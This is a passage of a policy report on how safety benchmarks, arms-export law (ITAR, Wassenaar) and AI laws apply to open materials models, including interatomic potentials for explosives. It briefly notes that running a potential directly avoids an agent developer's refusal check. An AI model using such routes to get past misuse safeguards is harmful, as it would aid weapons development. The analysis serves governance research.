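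Safety tests use the same category. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, say that two earlier benchmarks, AILuminate and AIR-Bench 2024, cover CBRNE risks. Their own benchmark includes requests for help with weapons and hazardous materials. They also list materials design, along with biology and chemistry, as a field where AI could speed up the discovery of harmful knowledge. But the 22 systems they evaluated were all large language models. This sort of test can't be run on a potential, which can't answer written questions.

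Some benchmarks distinguish a dangerous substance from a dangerous request. *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 618 hazardous molecules from regulatory sources and earlier safety studies, and pairs them with harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and legitimate ones, which it should answer. The distinction matters for explosives because a safety officer and a bomb-maker may ask about the same compound. A language model can at least look for signs of intent in the wording of a request, but a potential receives no text.

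Part of the difference in treatment is justified. A language model can explain a procedure, answer follow-up questions and help someone who is stuck, so it could narrow the gap in know-how that protects against misuse by individuals. It also usually runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account. A downloaded potential can't explain anything, and its developer can't control who uses it. But these differences don't justify ignoring state programmes, which don't need explanations and could make good use of fast calculations.

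Lists of hazardous molecules are also weak in this area because they leave out compounds that nobody has made. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) describes an early agent that could plan experiments and look up information. The agent's developers found that it detected misuse mainly when the compound was already known. When asked about a prescription painkiller, it objected only after reading about the link to a controlled drug. Newer models reason much better and may recognise a dangerous compound from its structure, but a test built from regulatory lists would not show whether they do.

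Language models can now act as agents that run scientific software for their users. If someone asks an agent to simulate a new explosive with a downloaded potential, the language model's developer still has a chance to refuse the request. Someone who can run the potential without an agent can avoid that check.

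## How arms, export and AI rules apply to open models and data

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own usage policies, but governments have binding rules. Arms-export law has covered explosives and information about them for decades, and several newer laws cover AI models. Weights posted online are immediately available abroad, so an export rule could in principle stop an open release. In practice, these laws rarely apply to a published materials model, because arms law makes large exceptions for published science and AI law mostly covers larger, more general models.

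### Energetic materials on the munitions lists

The United States regulates military exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which Meta's licences refer to. The State Department administers them, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. They apply to everything on the US Munitions List, whose Category V covers explosives, propellants and pyrotechnics, and ingredients such as oxidisers, binders and precursors.

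eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the government's online text as of 9 July 2026, has 38 entries for explosives alone. The first 36 name particular substances or families. The last two set limits on performance instead, so they can cover compounds that nobody had made when officials wrote the list. The lists of hazardous molecules used to test language models have no such catch-all.

Other entries depend on secrecy or funding. One covers any energetic material that is classified or being developed with classified information. Another covers developmental explosives that the Department of Defense has funded since January 2015, unless the contract identifies both civil and military uses. The same molecule can therefore be on or off the list depending on who funded the work.

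Category V also covers "technical data" directly related to these materials. According to the copy of the regulations on the reference site CustomsMobile, technical data includes software directly related to defence articles (the legal term for items on the list), but excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in universities and information in the public domain.

Most other arms-exporting democracies work from a munitions list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that does not include China. Each member puts the list into its own law. Item ML8 covers energetic materials, ML21 covers software, and ML22 covers technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop or produce a listed item. ML22 exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which Wassenaar defines as work not aimed mainly at a practical goal.

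The US Commerce Department has a separate list for goods with civilian uses, which includes some products that contain a listed explosive but don't count as weapons. *Classification Details* summarizes one entry, which covers commercial charges and devices containing energetic materials from the Wassenaar list. A quarry's blasting supplies can come under the Commerce list and face lighter rules than weapons do.

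### A university publishes two potentials

Suppose a chemistry group at an American university trains a general potential on Meta's OMol25 and posts the weights, code and paper online. The model can estimate the energy of a listed explosive, but it can do the same for aspirin, as can any DFT program, so it is hard to argue that the model is "directly related" to explosives. That leaves the Commerce Department's rules for civilian and dual-use technology. The group needs no licence because those rules do not apply to published technology and software, and they explicitly count posting on a public website as publication.

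The group then trains a second potential only on known explosives, several of which are on the Munitions List. The group has no classified data, no military funding and no agreement that lets a sponsor block publication.

The second model may well count as technical data. It is meant to predict how listed explosives behave, and its developers, like the Beijing team, might well advertise it as a way to speed up the development of new ones. But it gives no instructions for making anything, and DFT can do everything it does. ITAR does not define "directly related". The university could ask the State Department for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, though there seems to be no public ruling on an interatomic potential.

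If the model is technical data, the group needs an exclusion. Ohio University's *Exclusions from ITAR and EAR* lists the ways information enters the public domain under ITAR, including bookshops, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at accredited American universities. A 1985 presidential directive, cited by Berkeley Lab, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial development and production. Because the definition includes applied research, a practical aim does not disqualify the group, though it might under Wassenaar's narrower wording.

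The second model therefore probably qualifies for the exclusion, as long as the group has kept the project open. It loses the exclusion if the university accepts restrictions on publishing the results, or if the US government funds the work and imposes specific controls on access and dissemination, according to the rule as posted on CustomsMobile. The exclusion did not cover the work of J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee. A jury convicted him in 2008 of illegally exporting data from an Air Force drone project, partly because he had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to it.

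Even after publishing a model, a group may need a licence to help some of its users. Assistance to foreigners in designing, producing or using a defence article is a "defense service", and UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases* warns that this can need a licence even if the information involved is public. The University of Mississippi's guidance similarly says that the exclusions cover research results, not equipment or training. A foreign arms company could download the weights freely, but helping it adapt them to a new explosive without a licence might be a crime.

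Sanctions may also restrict sharing. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* cautions that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence. Posting a file publicly is different from emailing it to someone in such a country.

ITAR's fundamental-research route covers only "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.", according to the wording Stony Brook University reproduces, so Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta would have to rely on another route into the public domain. This matters little for general materials models, which probably don't need an exclusion, but it would matter a good deal if one of these companies released a model for explosives.

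ITAR also has little effect on work that begins abroad. The Beijing potential is not an American export, so US law did not prevent its release. Chinese arms-export law may have applied, but the paper doesn't mention any approval.

### What no court has settled

Nobody has ruled on how arms law classifies model weights. ITAR's definition of software includes algorithms and application programs, but a file of trained numbers is neither in the ordinary sense. The weights might instead be information, like a table of measurements, or a tool produced by the research. The classification matters because the exclusions were written with papers and data in mind, and a lawyer could argue that a working simulator is more than a research result.

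A larger dispute is whether people may put technical data into the public domain without government approval. ITAR's list of ways to do so doesn't mention the internet, and one of them requires a government agency's approval first. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions of public domain and fundamental research. The draft would have recognised internet posting but required authorisation before anyone released technical data, which the department maintained was already the law. Critics saw this requirement as censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The department did not adopt that part of the proposal.

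Defense Distributed, a group that had posted files for 3D-printed guns, sued the State Department in 2015. A federal appeals court refused to let the group put the files back online while the case continued, but did not decide whether free speech protected them. The parties settled in 2018. The free speech argument for protecting a model's weights is probably weaker than for a paper, because weights are run on a computer rather than read by people, but American courts have treated source code as speech.

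In 2013, a Dutch court held that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence to send a paper on bird flu to an American journal. The court found that the exemption for basic research did not apply because the work had a practical aim, and that the unpublished paper was not yet in the public domain. Under this reasoning, anyone planning to publish an interatomic potential for explosives in Europe could not rely on the public-domain exemption for its first release. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether these exemptions cover a first publication.

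Public domain status under ITAR has nothing to do with copyright, as the University of Mississippi points out, so a non-commercial licence like GNoME's doesn't affect it. But the information must be generally accessible, and Ohio University's list requires subscriptions to be open to anyone "without restriction". A developer who checks names and turns away some countries, as Meta does for UMA, may not meet that condition. This hardly matters for UMA, but a developer who screened users of an interatomic potential for explosives could need an export licence even though one who gave the weights to everybody did not.

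### Why AI laws miss materials models

AI laws mostly define the models they cover by size, computing power and breadth of use. Materials models are too small and specialised to meet any of these criteria.

| Rule | Main test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Wide range of uses, at least tens of billions of parameters, and strong performance at dangerous tasks | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
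| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks; extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adopted 2024, duties since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | General-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |

MatterGen has 46.8 million parameters. Even if "tens of billions" means only ten billion, the threshold in the American order was

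10,000,000,000 / 46,800,000 ≈ 214

times higher. UMA-M has 1.4 billion parameters and is still well short. The order's examples of dangerous tasks included helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not conventional explosives. It did set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Officials evidently accepted that a small specialised model could be dangerous, but they made no such exception for chemistry or materials. At roughly 10²² operations, UMA would have fallen below the biological threshold too.

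President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so its definition no longer applies. The EU's definition is in force, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for the AI Act suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A potential generates none of these, and the guidelines' examples of models that are not general-purpose include one built to simulate weather or other physical systems.

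The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Whether this covers MACE-MP-0 is debatable, because a battery company can use it to develop products. This matters little in practice, since an interatomic potential that missed the exemption would still not be a general-purpose model. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. An interatomic potential for explosives may therefore fall outside the Act whether a civilian laboratory uses it for research or an army uses it for defence.

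Lowering the thresholds would be a clumsy way to include materials models. A common estimate for the cost of training a language model is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A language model with only a billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, takes about

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹² ≈ 10²² operations

which is about the same as UMA. A rule that used this level of computing to catch UMA would also catch language models small enough to run on a phone. MatterGen would still escape. Its eight A100 chips could have performed at most about 10²¹ operations in six days. If a government wanted to regulate materials models, it would have to define them by what they do.

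### The American control on weights

The United States briefly tried to control the export of model weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten thousand times the number used to train UMA. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rules, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework, so the control never had much practical effect.

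The framework did not apply to open weights, partly because published software is generally outside the Commerce Department's rules. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing a model's weights. The framework also left out closed models less capable than the best open one, since a rival could use the open model instead. Of the materials models in this report, it could have applied only to those with withheld weights, such as GNoME, and GNoME's networks were far too small to be covered.

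The same principle weakens the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that can receive American technology only under licence. The China Academy of Engineering Physics has been on it since 1997. A supplier needs a licence to send the academy controlled equipment, but the academy's researchers can use published weights like anyone else.

The US government can also restrict a single model. In July 2026, the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's weekly trade bulletin (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core AI model. Such an order doesn't require a general threshold, so even a small materials model could be subject to one.

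### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) sorted the 23 AI items into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's published explanation mentions scientific or materials models. The comment period closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register before transferring or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad.

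The draft is lenient toward open releases. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it should not cover the Beijing explosives potential. According to Xinhua's account of the revision (Xie and Huang, 2026), new open-source releases of restricted technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as the developer applies. Under the draft, selling access through a website or programming interface is not an export, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad generally is.

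China's size limits would exempt materials models as easily as the American and European ones do. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives examples of the limits in a commentary on the "Chinese AI ban": more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. It also reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

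One part of the draft could cover a small model, however. China classes some data as "core" or "important" to national security. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft would ban exports of large models trained on core data and restrict those trained on important data, whatever their size. An interatomic potential is not usually considered a large model, so this rule may not cover it either. But if officials applied the same principle to potentials, one trained on a weapons laboratory's unpublished tests would be an obvious candidate. Restricting potentials by their training data is better than restricting them by size, because the danger comes from the secret measurements a potential would add to public knowledge, and its parameter count is almost no guide to that.

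The draft would restrict exports of agents above a certain level of performance and ban exports of those built mainly for defence or other sensitive government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the same ban. An agent that ran explosives simulations for the military could presumably fall under the ban, though the simulation software would not necessarily be covered.

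### Competition as a reason to restrict

Governments cite both misuse and rivalry as reasons for these controls. China's Commerce Ministry warned that non-state actors could obtain AI that writes malicious code. Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) emphasised misuse, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead described tools that Beijing considers vital to competing with Washington. The ministry denies that the measures target any country.

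The items outside AI suggest that competition matters a great deal, since twelve concern solar power, which is unlikely to be used as a weapon. The draft would ban exports of the technology for making perovskite solar modules and restrict know-how for large polysilicon plants. Perovskites are also a popular subject for materials models, but the ministries chose to protect manufacturing methods rather than predictions. A rival can get a list of promising crystals from GNoME's repository, but learning to make one cheaply and reliably takes years, so a country that already knows how has a commercial advantage.

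This rivalry also affects open models. In July 2026, the research firm Trivium China described Beijing as moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad, just as Washington was moving to limit their entry into the United States. The October draft was milder on open releases than that description suggested. The Shenzhen centre's August 2026 bulletin reported that the US Defense Department had told 30 American universities to audit their work with foreign institutions on one of the department's watch lists. Such an audit affects joint research, not downloads, but a university that fears losing its funding may become more cautious about both.

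The Genesis Mission could affect materials models more directly. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, describing AI as a race for technological dominance and comparing the effort to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform for training scientific models and agents. Critical materials are among the priorities. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Periodic Labs, which GNoME's Cubuk co-founded.

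The order calls for vetting outside users, strict rules on access to data and models, compliance with classification and export controls, and data-use and model-sharing agreements with partners. It leaves open whether laboratories will publish the weights of the models they train. These access rules are stricter than those for the Materials Project and OMol25, which the department's laboratories also helped build.

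Some of the new models will probably be open, because the laboratories have a strong tradition of publishing and their scientists want others to use their work. But a model trained on unpublished government data is valuable in a way that one trained on the Materials Project is not, and officials who see science as a race have a reason to keep it from rivals even if it would be useless to a terrorist. So far competition has led governments to restrict chips, data and manufacturing know-how. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have restricted a materials model for that reason, though this seems most likely to change with Genesis.

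The platform's rules could also count as the kind of controls that disqualify government-funded research from its exclusion under ITAR. A university team that trained a battery model on the platform would not need the exclusion. But a team that trained an explosives potential there might lose it, and would then need the State Department's permission to publish the weights. If the team had done the same work on its own computers, it could have published them freely.
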